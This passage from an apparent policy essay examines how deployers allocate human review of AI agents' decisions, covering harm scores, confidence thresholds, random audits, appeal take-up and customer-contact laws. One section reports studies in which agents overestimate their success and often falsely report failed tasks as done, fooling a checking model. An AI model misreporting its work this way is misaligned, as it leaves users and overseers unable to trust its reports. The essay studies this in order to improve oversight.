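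Welfare weights raise a separate problem because they need income data. A bank can see deposits, but a phone company would have to collect the information or infer it from something like a postcode, which is intrusive, often wrong and possibly discriminatory. Weighting types of case is safer. A deployer can estimate the likely loss well enough from the fact that an account receives wages or a phone line is prepaid, without keeping a file on its owner. But this approach can repeat the mistake made in Eldridge's case, where a reasonable average hid a family in serious trouble. A deployer can reduce that risk by starting from the score for the type and raising it when someone provides evidence of unusual hardship. The United States already did something like this for disabled workers in 1974. About 480,000 of the two million on Social Security also received a means-tested benefit, which came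 with a right to a hearing before the payments stopped.

### Who does the scoring

Under the Canadian directive, each department scores its own systems and must have a person decide every case if a system scores above Level II, which gives it a reason to score low. A company that estimates its customers' losses has a similar incentive, because a higher estimate means a larger wage bill. A low score is hard to prove dishonest, since raters can disagree in good faith about which actions are risky, as in the simulated test of coding agents' actions.

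For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, which covers 42 departments and agencies. In their entries, departments emphasised technical capabilities and efficiency and left out much of the human discretion, training and uncertainty involved in running the systems. Das and colleagues studied only the entries, so departments may understand the risks better than they describe them. Still, an outsider would find little in the register to check a harm score against.

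Courts may not fill the gap. In *Eldridge*, the Supreme Court gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the programme, and those officials would also have had to pay for the extra hearings.

Canada requires departments to publish their completed assessments. From Level II upwards, they must also consult at least one outside expert, or two at Level IV, and publish the review or a summary. But Level I requires no outside review, so a department that scores a system too low can avoid the people who might notice the error. Choosing some Level I systems at random for outside review would address this. The draft amendments would also have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides and act on what they find, so they could compare the predicted harm with what happened.

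A private deployer could do something similar by having outsiders rescore a random sample of cases without seeing the deployer's scores. Green would require public approval, which suits a benefits system that will run for years better than an agent that its maker updates every few weeks.

### People who aren't customers

Losses are easiest to overlook when they fall on people with no account, case number or way to complain. Canada's directive covers decisions about clients, whom the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as individuals or businesses. A factory that applies for a permit therefore counts as a client, but the neighbours who will breathe its fumes do not.

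The questionnaire partly makes up for this by including questions about effects on communities and ecosystems. Effects on the neighbours can therefore raise the system's score, but a higher score doesn't entitle them to learn anything about the decision. The 2023 directive required departments to explain decisions to "affected individuals", and the draft amendments changed that phrase to "clients".

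Outsiders also tend to suffer when an agent wrongly approves a request. The factory's owner will complain if the agent wrongly refuses the permit, but not if it wrongly grants one and the neighbours bear the loss. Meta's cross-check similarly overlooked harmful posts that were left up. A harm score has to include both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, or it will only measure harm to whoever made the request.

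Before launch, a deployer can list, for each type of action, who loses if the agent wrongly agrees and who loses if it wrongly refuses. The deployer won't think of everyone. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups in consultations where possible, and they are likely to think of losses the deployer missed. A rough figure for the neighbours' loss is better than leaving it out, because an omitted loss counts as zero.

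### Small losses to many and large losses to few

Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two cases, which are equally likely to be wrong. The first is a pricing rule that may be overcharging 5,000 customers by $2 each, or $10,000 in total. The second is a frozen wage account, where an error would cost the owner $1,500. Even with a weight of 4.2, the frozen account comes to only about $6,300, so the formula selects the pricing rule.

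Many people would choose the account, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a reason in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon argues that the station should interrupt it, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

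Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms across people in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Lower speed limits would save some lives but slightly delay a great many drivers. Most people don't think governments must keep lowering them, so it seems that enough small inconveniences can outweigh a death.

Welfare weights favour the person with the concentrated loss, but they don't settle the dispute. If everyone earns $2,000 a month and the exponent is 1.3, one person's loss of $1,500 is as bad as about 3,400 people losing a dollar each. Without the weights, the figure would be 1,500. Some number of one-dollar losses still outweighs the large one, and Scanlon objects to there being any such number.

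Deployers usually face a milder conflict than the philosophy suggests. The bank can refund a $2 overcharge automatically next week, and the delay barely harms each customer. But the owner of the frozen account may miss the rent on Friday. The reviewer should take the account first, because more of that loss becomes permanent during the wait. The pricing rule can go to the front of the queue the next morning.

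The greater danger is that nobody looks at the small losses. If the overcharges appear in the queue as 5,000 separate cases of $2, each ranks near the bottom, even though reviewing one could reveal the rule that caused them all. A deployer can avoid this by grouping similar decisions and reviewing a random sample from each group. If a fault affects one decision in ten and reviewers catch half the errors they see, 60 reviews give about a 95% chance of catching at least one example. If it affects one in a hundred, the same chance requires about 600 reviews.

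A conflict remains when neither loss is reversible and the reviewer can prevent only one. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a middle position of adding up smaller losses only if each is serious enough to be relevant beside the largest one. On that view, no number of $2 losses could outweigh the loss of a family's home, but a hundred people each losing a week's wages might. The deployer has to use judgment to set the threshold, and should do so before the cases arrive, when it doesn't yet know which customers will be on each side.

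## Ranking by the machine's own confidence, and whom that passes over

Every basis of allocation needs an estimate of the chance that a decision is wrong. Deployers often use a confidence score from the model. The score can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, the figure it outputs when prompted to rate its certainty, or the share of repeated runs that reach the same answer. People review the cases with low scores, and the other decisions stand without review. This takes little extra work and usually raises average accuracy. But if a wrong decision about someone gets a high score, their case never reaches a reviewer.

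### Two ways to hand over a case

In selective classification, the machine decides a case when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise hands it to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that the cheapest threshold is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c}{L},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a review and $L$ the cost of an error. This is the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost, with calibrated scores and a reviewer who is always right.

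Because the threshold depends on $L$, a deployer that selects cases by confidence still has to choose whose loss to count. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that estimates the cost of an error from the revenue lost when customers leave. At $10 a review, a case with $1,000 of revenue at risk would go to a person whenever confidence was below 99%, while a case with $50 at risk would go to a person only when confidence was below 80%.

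Learning to defer also estimates how often the human reviewer would be wrong. In an invented example, a refund agent can hand over one case out of three.

| Case | Chance the machine is right | Chance the reviewer is right | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| Handwritten receipt | 85% | 98% | +13 points |
| Standard return | 99% | 99% | 0 |

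Selective classification sends a reviewer the photograph, because the machine is least confident about it, while learning to defer sends the receipt, because a person helps most there. Learning to defer needs records of human decisions on similar cases, and it usually assumes that the mix of cases reviewers receive doesn't affect their accuracy.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found reason to doubt that assumption. They showed that hand-over rules send people a lopsided mix. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images, three rules handed people 38% to 48% of that class but only 10% of all cases. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each into smooth and non-smooth. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. After a long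 run of identical answers, they seemed to expect a change and switched wrongly. The participants were paid volunteers who got no feedback, so trained reviewers might do better. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the queue is lopsided, which would take almost no effort.

### Errors the machine is sure about

The main warning about confidence comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained standard models on five public datasets: celebrity photographs, bird photographs, chest X-rays, online comments and sentence pairs. They chose datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

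Jones and colleagues formed groups by combining the correct answer with the shortcut, such as "fluid, no tube". They raised the confidence threshold step by step and recorded the accuracy of the decisions the machine kept. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On the sentence pairs, when the machine kept half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the machine kept fewer cases. On the other three datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

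This can happen even when every group gets the same share of reviews. In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 10,000 cases and sends the 2,000 it is least sure about to human reviewers.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors before review | 450 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Cases handed over | 1,800 | 200 |
| Errors among those cases | 360 | 30 |
| Error rate in the cases the machine keeps | 1.25% | 8.75% |
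| Errors left if reviewers correct 60% of those they see | 234 (2.6%) | 82 (8.2%) |

Review lowers the overall error rate from 5.5% to 2% in the cases the machine keeps, but it widens the gap between the groups. The small group's error rate was twice the large group's before review and is about three times as high afterwards. Reviewers looked at a fifth of the cases in each group, and most of the small group's errors were in the four-fifths they didn't look at.

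Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Handing over uncertain cases removes those with margins near zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve, the remaining decisions are mostly correct when the curve is centred well above zero and mostly confident errors when it is centred below zero. Suppose the margins have a standard deviation of 1 and the machine hands over everything between −1 and 1. With a centre of 1, accuracy rises from 84% across all decisions to 96% on those the machine keeps. With a centre of −0.25, it falls from 40% to 32%.

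Few deployers would keep an agent that was wrong more than half the time for some group, so the more realistic danger is that the gap between groups widens while everyone's accuracy improves. Jones and colleagues also measured only the decisions the machine kept. Once people have reviewed the rest, a group can end up with fewer errors in total, as in the example, even though it gains less than others. Most of the groups in the study weren't demographic, although the celebrity photographs were grouped partly by gender.

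### Tests on language models and agents

AI agents tend to overrate their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model estimated that it had succeeded at 77% of tasks, when the actual figure was 22%. Asking it to look for bugs in its work gave more realistic estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models from three families on 1,140 coding tasks and found that all of them overestimated their success, though newer Claude models did so less.

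*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that carry out tasks in personal apps. Among agents that signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures ended with the agent reporting success. Adding a second language model to check the work didn't solve the problem, because the checker treated a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done.

If a model overrated every case equally, the order of the queue wouldn't change, and a deployer with 960 reviews a day could still review the 960 cases with the lowest scores. The order goes wrong when overconfidence varies from one kind of case to another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found large variation of this kind when they tested eight language models on recorded human decisions. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were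 as much as 38 points too low on loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. In a shared queue, loan applications would take reviews away from comments that the model was more likely to have misjudged.

The models also differed widely, even within the same family, in the level of accuracy they needed before they would act without a person, from about 53% to more than 90%. Telling them how serious an error would be and letting them reason at length helped. GPT-5-mini made the right choice between acting and escalating in 87% of cases, up from 65%. But the models had been told how accurate their predictions were likely to be, which a deployed agent usually doesn't know.

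In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested whether a patient's identity affects a model's confidence. They took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams, added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion, and gave them to nine language models. They measured confidence by how often a model chose the same answer in ten attempts. When the sentence identified the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.05 points and its confidence by only 0.13. In 10,000 such cases, the model would make about 305 more errors, but a confidence threshold would send few extra cases to a clinician.

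Nearly half of that drop may come from adding any such sentence, because identifying the patient as heterosexual also cut accuracy, by 1.40 points. The newer GPT-5.1 lost less accuracy on these questions, and its confidence fell by about as much. But in one open-ended answer, it attributed a patient's kidney failure to HIV instead of liver disease, and its confidence stayed high even though nothing in the case supported that explanation.

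Agents also appear to serve some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared agents' success with speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Success was nearly 12 points lower for African American Vernacular English speakers aged 35 to 54, and 19 points lower for those 55 and older. A confidence threshold would send more of these conversations to human reviewers if the agents were less confident in them, but the comparison doesn't show whether they were. If they weren't, most of the extra failures would go unreviewed.

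There seems to be no test that follows an agent's decisions through hand-over and human review and reports the remaining errors by demographic group. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes a similar gap in medical imaging, where the standard fairness tests ignore hand-over. A deployer therefore has no good grounds for assuming either that its agent has the problem Jones and colleagues found or that it doesn't.

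### When going to a person is the disadvantage

Handing uncertain cases to human reviewers can also hurt people whose cases the machine would have decided correctly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this risk under UK law, using hypothetical lending and sentencing decisions rather than an experiment. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are poorly represented in their training data, so a lender that hands over uncertain cases may send more applicants from those groups to manual review. Those applicants wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get.

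UK law treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a confidence threshold could meet that description. They prefer to show the decision-maker the uncertain prediction with a warning instead of withholding it. But a lender who sees the warning may also reject someone the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most people's overrides of an algorithm either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. They leave it to future studies to test whether warnings lead to more overrides for some groups than others.

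A group can therefore lose because its errors go unreviewed or because its correct decisions get stuck in the queue. To tell which is happening, a deployer needs three figures for each group: the share of cases handed over, the error rate in those the machine keeps, and the error rate after review. Relying on one figure can mislead, as *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) shows. It tested language models that infer demographic traits from names and may decline to answer. The model that was most accurate on the names it answered gave the most biased estimate of an age gap, because the names it skipped weren't a random selection.

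### Making the model equally accurate first

Jones and colleagues found that hand-over worked better when the model was already about equally accurate for every group. They retrained their models to reduce error in the worst-performing group instead of average error. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as the machine handed over more cases, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This training requires data labelled by group, and a deployer that rents a language model from a supplier usually can't retrain it this way.

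An agent can be equally accurate for two groups and still leave more errors in one of them after review. Suppose it makes 100 errors in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and reviewers see only the cases where its confidence is low. Those cases include 80 of the errors in the first group and 30 in the second. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see in either group, 52 errors remain in the first and 82 in the second. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) makes the general point that a fair model and a fair reviewer can still form an unfair system. Its method sets the machine's decisions and the hand-over rule together, with limits on both the difference between groups and the number of cases people review.

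### Thresholds set by group

A deployer that can't retrain the model can set a different threshold for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a method that works on top of an existing model and lets the deployer choose what share of each group's cases to send to reviewers, including a higher share for a disadvantaged group. The method gives groups equal rates of favourable decisions among the cases the machine decides, which isn't the same as equal error rates. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that it assumes reviewers will handle the remaining cases accurately and fairly.

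Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used separate thresholds to limit errors in each group. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. With thresholds for each subject and level of difficulty, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one of the two question sets, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. For an agent with 10,000 cases a day, a drop of that size would leave people 2,200 to 3,700 more cases to review. If each case took ten minutes, the deployer would need roughly 46 to 77 more reviewers.

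Salem and colleagues grouped questions rather than people. A threshold based on race or sex is legally riskier because the system has to use that characteristic to decide who gets a review. An earlier version of *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that explicit treatment by group may itself be direct discrimination, which UK law almost never allows a deployer to justify. The current version lists group thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives to handing over every uncertain case. The law is unsettled, partly because it is hard to decide who is worse off. The group reviewed more often is better protected if reviews mostly correct errors, but waits longer if they mostly cause delays.

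As with welfare weights, setting rules by type of case avoids some of this risk. A bank could use a stricter threshold for conversations in a language its agent handles badly, without recording anyone's ethnicity. Language can still correlate closely with ethnicity, so the bank might have to show that the rule is proportionate. It would also need evidence other than confidence scores that its agent makes more errors in those conversations.

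### How many random audits it takes

In a random audit, people review cases drawn by lot, regardless of the machine's confidence score. Unlike planted errors, which test the reviewers, these audits test the machine's decisions, including those with high confidence scores. A lottery can also be a fair way to allocate reviews, but here its purpose is measurement.

Suppose a deployer knows that its agent is wrong in 2% of cases overall and suspects that the rate in a small group is 6%. It audits $n$ of that group's cases and raises an alarm if it finds at least $k$ errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of an alarm is

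$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Suppose a reviewer audits 131 of the group's cases and raises an alarm at six errors. The chance of a false alarm is 4.9% if the group's error rate is really 2%, and the chance of detecting a rate of 6% is 80%. The audit costs $1,310 at $10 a review and takes one reviewer less than three days.

That figure assumes that auditors catch every error and that the deployer already knows the 2% rate. The next table relaxes each assumption, keeping the chance of detection at about 80% and the chance of a false alarm at about 5%.

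| Comparison | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| Small group against a known rate of 2% | 131 |
| The same, if auditors catch only 60% of errors | About 220 |
| Two groups whose rates are both unknown | About 376 in each |

The deployer also has to find the group's cases. If the group makes up 5% of customers, a lottery among all customers would need about 2,600 audits to include 131 of its members, which would take 27 days at 96 audits a day. A lottery within the group would take only two days, but the deployer would have to know who belongs to the group, which it may be unable or unwilling to record. It could instead ask a sample of customers to volunteer the information for the audit alone, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A deployer that checks 20 groups this way should also expect about one false alarm even if none of them has a higher error rate. It can repeat the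 audit with new cases before acting on an alarm.

Audits take reviewers away from cases that are more likely to be wrong. Even at a 6% error rate, 131 audits would find only about eight errors. They are useful mainly for what the deployer changes as a result, such as the threshold for a type of case or the agent's instructions. UK public bodies may have little choice but to audit. In a 2020 case that Sargeant and colleagues discuss, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the claimant didn't have to prove that it was.

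### Learning where another human check helps most

A deployer with many groups or types of case could audit them all equally, but some need more checks than others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, developed a method that learns where human answers, or labels, are worth most while it is collecting them. It was designed for work such as estimating customers' opinions, where an AI system predicts the answers and people supply some real ones to correct the predictions. If the difficulty of each task were known, the best number of labels for task $q$ would follow

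$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}},$$

where $w_q$ is the task's importance, $c_q$ is the cost of a label, and $A_q$ is the difficulty, meaning how much people's answers still vary after the AI's predictions have been taken into account.

Because each task's difficulty is unknown at first, the method estimates it from the labels collected so far. It gives the next label to the task where it could plausibly improve the estimate most for its cost. Tasks with few labels get extra priority because they may be harder than they look. In a survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 4.5% fewer labels. In simulated data, where the tasks differed more, the reduction reached 22.7%.

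The method is designed to make estimates accurate, not to make them fair or to find individual mistakes to correct. Ye and colleagues suggest setting the weights by economic value, such as profit margins or the risk of losing customers. All else being equal, a customer segment with a ninth of another's weight gets a third as many labels.

A deployer could still use the same formula for random audits, with weights that suit its purpose. Suppose it has 400 audits to split between two groups. The small group makes up 5% of customers and has a 6% error rate, compared with 2% for everyone else. If the deployer wants the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, the formula gives the small group about 33 audits. If it wants to estimate each group's rate and weights the groups equally, the small group gets about 250. With 33 audits, the deployer would probably miss the difference between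 2% and 6%.

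## Review on request: who asks and who does not

A deployer that can't tell which of its agent's decisions are wrong can offer review on request and check only the decisions people appeal. This method needs no harm or confidence scores, and it gives every customer the same right to a review. How evenly it corrects errors depends on take-up, the share of people entitled to a review who ask for one.

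### Why deployers like appeals

Customers have information about their cases that an agent lacks, such as whether a parcel arrived broken. If people with good claims appeal more often than people with weak ones, reviewers will find a higher share of errors among appeals than in a random sample of refusals. Suppose an agent refuses 10,000 claims and 500 of the refusals are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly refused customers appeal and only 1% of the others do, reviewers get 145 appeals, 50 of which involve an error. That is about one appeal in three, compared with one in twenty of all refusals. An appeal may also include new evidence, such as a photograph or a doctor's letter.

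The deployer saves money too, because it reviews 145 cases instead of 10,000. The other 450 wrong refusals stand.

People can also use a right of appeal to excuse careless first decisions. Material submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) quotes a physician at the insurer Elevance who had 10 or 15 minutes for each review, which wasn't always enough. The physician had heard at work that "denying things is OK because people can appeal". This is one unnamed doctor's account of decisions made by people, but a deployer could reason the same way about an agent.

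### How rarely patients appeal

The best figures on appeals come from US health insurance. They cover all denials, whether software or a person made them, so they show how people respond to a refusal but are weak evidence of how accurate AI agents are.

Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, so only about one denial in 900 was reversed on appeal. Customers who lose an appeal can often take the case to an independent reviewer, but they did so in at least 5,881 cases, about 4% of the appeals they had lost. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34%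 of marketplace customers knew they had a right to independent review.

Patients are less passive than the 0.3% figure suggests. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, for 25% of in-network denials and a lack of medical necessity for only 5%. Many of these denials may have cost the patient nothing. If a doctor's office files a new claim instead of correcting the old one, the old one still counts as denied even when the insurer pays the new one. The appeal rate is higher, though still low, when counted by person instead of by claim. One in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year told KFF they had filed a formal appeal.

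Patients have more at stake in prior authorisation, where an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures from the largest insurers in three markets. The table covers standard (non-urgent) requests.

| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
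|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans for people on Medicare, mostly over 65) | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% |

Patients rarely appeal these denials either. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. Federal inspectors have suggested that this automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. If so, the 67% may partly reflect better reviews of appeals, as well as worse initial decisions.

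### Who challenges a denial

Unequal treatment can start before anyone appeals. In *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) studied 1.5 million privately insured patients who received services such as cancer screening and contraception between 2017 and 2020. US law makes most of this care free to the patient. Insurers denied it 2.11% of the time for patients with household incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% of the time for those with $100,000 or more. After adjusting for the service, the insurer and the patient's location, the poorest group still had 43% higher odds of a denial. Asian, Black and Hispanic patients also had higher odds than white patients. A gap by education disappeared after adjustment.

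Doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of the denied claims. The median unpaid amount was $412 for low-income patients and $365 for high-income patients, although some doctors may have written off the money instead of billing patients for it.

The same group later studied who challenges a denial, using 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports that patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, were less likely to challenge a denial and less likely to win. The difference in outcomes was small. About 48% of denials were reversed for low-income households and 52% for those above $100,000, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025). Education made no measurable difference to whether people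 challenged a denial or won.

Michal Horný, who worked on both studies, suspects the obstacle is time. A warehouse worker "cannot be on the phone for an hour, talking to a robot", he said in NEPM's *Low income patients more likely to have health claims denied, research finds* (2025). The lack of an education gap fits that explanation, because having a degree doesn't free up time during a shift. But the data didn't show whether the patient or the doctor's office started each challenge, so the income gap could also exist because poorer patients use clinics with fewer billing staff.

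*Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) drew on a survey of 1,340 US adults and 110 interviews with patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Less affluent people and people who underestimated how often appeals succeed were significantly less likely to appeal a refusal. A deployer could cheaply address the second problem by printing the success rate in every refusal notice, but few companies would want to publicize it.

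None of these studies compares appeals by language. People who don't speak the insurer's language well probably appeal less, because they have to understand a refusal before they can argue with it, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. A deployer with customers in several languages could measure it from its own records.

Doctors and hospitals can also appeal. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) examines appeals by safety-net providers, which treat the most patients on low incomes. The study used 234 million claims from 2019 and counted any resubmitted claim as an appeal. Each pair in the table gives safety-net providers first and all others second, as shares of the claims' value.

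| Type of claim | Denied at first | Denials overturned | Denied in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' services | 13.6%, 9.2% | 46.2%, 51.3% | 7.3%, 4.5% |
| Hospital inpatient care | 18.3%, 14.7% | 64.0%, 70.7% | 6.6%, 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 13.3%, 12.9% | 57.8%, 50.9% | 5.6%, 6.3% |

Safety-net providers started with more denials and got a smaller share of them overturned, except in outpatient care. Weinreb and Landon suggest that these providers may have too few billing staff or too little bargaining power with insurers, that gaps in their patients' coverage may cause some denials, or that they may bill for more low-value care. The data don't show the reasons for denials, so the study can't separate these explanations.

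The overturn rates also show how much professional help matters. A denial is overturned only after someone contests it, so providers must have resubmitted at least 46% of the value they were denied in every category. HealthCare.gov customers formally appealed 0.3% of denials. The two figures count different things, and resubmitting a claim is much easier than filing an appeal, but hospitals also have staff whose job is to pursue denials, while most patients have no such help.

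### What the success rate of appeals leaves out

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those whose claims were denied. When insurers overturn 43% of appealed denials, that doesn't show that 43% of all denials are wrong, as critics of insurers sometimes argue. The tiny number of appeals also doesn't prove that nearly everyone is satisfied, though insurers can cite it that way.

Consider two invented deployers that each refuse 10,000 claims, receive 500 appeals and overturn 250. Their reviewers never make a mistake.

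| | First deployer | Second deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 (5%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Appeals from wrongly refused people | 250 (half of them) | 250 (one in twenty) |
| Appeals from correctly refused people | 250 | 250 |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |

The second deployer makes ten times as many mistakes as the first, but their published appeal statistics would be identical. The range of possible error rates is even wider for the HealthCare.gov insurers. Judging only from the number of appeals, their error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to over 99%, if all of those denials were wrong.

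Even among the cases people appeal, a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. The insurer may then have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. A random audit of refusals, including those nobody appealed, avoids self-selection. The auditors should record separately whether the decision was wrong on the original file and whether more evidence would have changed it.

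### Equal success rates and unequal corrections

Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 10% appeal. In the second, where more people work shifts or struggle with the language of the notice, 2% appeal. Half of the appeals succeed.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 20 |
| Corrections | 50 | 10 |
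| Errors that stand | 950 | 990 |

The first group gets five times as many corrections, although neither the agent nor the reviewers treated the two groups differently. A deployer that monitors only the success rate will see 50% in each group and miss the gap. Success rates can also mislead by being higher in the group that challenges fewer decisions. The UMass Amherst researchers found that patients from racial and ethnic minorities challenged fewer denials but won more often when they did, possibly because they challenged only the clearest errors.

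Better reviewers would help the first group more. If reviewers corrected every error people appealed, the first group would gain 50 corrections and the second only 10. Raising take-up in the second group to 10% would give it 40 more corrections, even with the existing reviewers.

The gap can also affect which of the agent's problems get fixed. If the deployer studies successful appeals to decide what to fix, 50 of its 60 examples will come from the first group, and it will probably fix that group's problems first. One remedy is to use each successful appeal to look for similar errors. When a reviewer finds that the agent misread a certain kind of receipt, the deployer can search for other refusals involving that kind of receipt and correct those too, including those nobody appealed.

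### The right to reach a person

California lawmakers have responded to complaints about chatbots by giving customers a right to human contact. AB 1609, enacted in September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to give them an appointment within one business day (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). It must also try to keep total hold time, including waits for a supervisor, under an hour. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and later ones up to $10,000, but only public prosecutors can sue.

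The law leaves out some people with serious grievances. It exempts credit-reporting agencies and hospitals, even for calls about hospital bills. It protects only customers with a California account address, so an outsider harmed by an agent can't use it. It also excludes services with a free version and paid upgrades, which may include many social networks.

Supporters and opponents argued mostly about speed. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a coalition of unions argued that customers spend hours away from their jobs trying to solve simple problems. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, objected in an industry letter (2026) that language barriers and complicated questions make calls longer, and that rigid limits could push staff to hurry. This matters for fairness because the customers who need the longest calls would suffer most if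 staff hurried. The final law eases some of that pressure by letting businesses offer an appointment instead.

Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), written about an earlier version of the bill with a five-minute limit, proposed measuring whether customers get their problems resolved, whether by a person or a chatbot. This is closer to what customers want. But the company would usually decide what counts as resolved, and a chatbot that ends a conversation can record it as a success. A regulator would therefore need to ask a sample of customers whether their problems were resolved.

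Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives consumers the right to talk to a human instead of an AI chatbot, but it covers only financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. Ireland signed it into national law on 3 July 2026 (Mason Hayes & Curran, *New rights for financial services consumers introduced*, 2026), about two weeks after the EU's deadline for applying it. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) described the right more broadly, reporting in July that "shoppers" in Ireland would soon have it.

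The text published by the Council of the European Union (2023) lets a consumer who is dealing with a chatbot or similar tool obtain "human intervention" before signing a contract. After signing, the consumer has this right only "in justified cases", and the preamble published by the European Union gives examples such as renewing a contract or facing major difficulties. The company must provide the person free of charge and in the same language as its information about the contract, so a consumer who reads that language badly has no right to help in another.

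### A person with power to change the decision

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a human who provides service or support. The EU directive requires a person to explain the contract so that the consumer understands its effects. Neither law requires that person to be able to change anything, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation requires someone who can change an automated decision.

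In the earlier example, a telephone company's AI agent wrongly cut off a courier's prepaid phone line. After 12 minutes on hold on a borrowed phone, the courier reaches an employee who sees the same screen as the agent and can't restore the line. The company has met the 15-minute target, but no human review has taken place. The employee could still help by passing the case to someone with more authority, though AB 1609 doesn't require the company to have such a person. If the case is passed on, AB 1609's limit on total waiting time applies.

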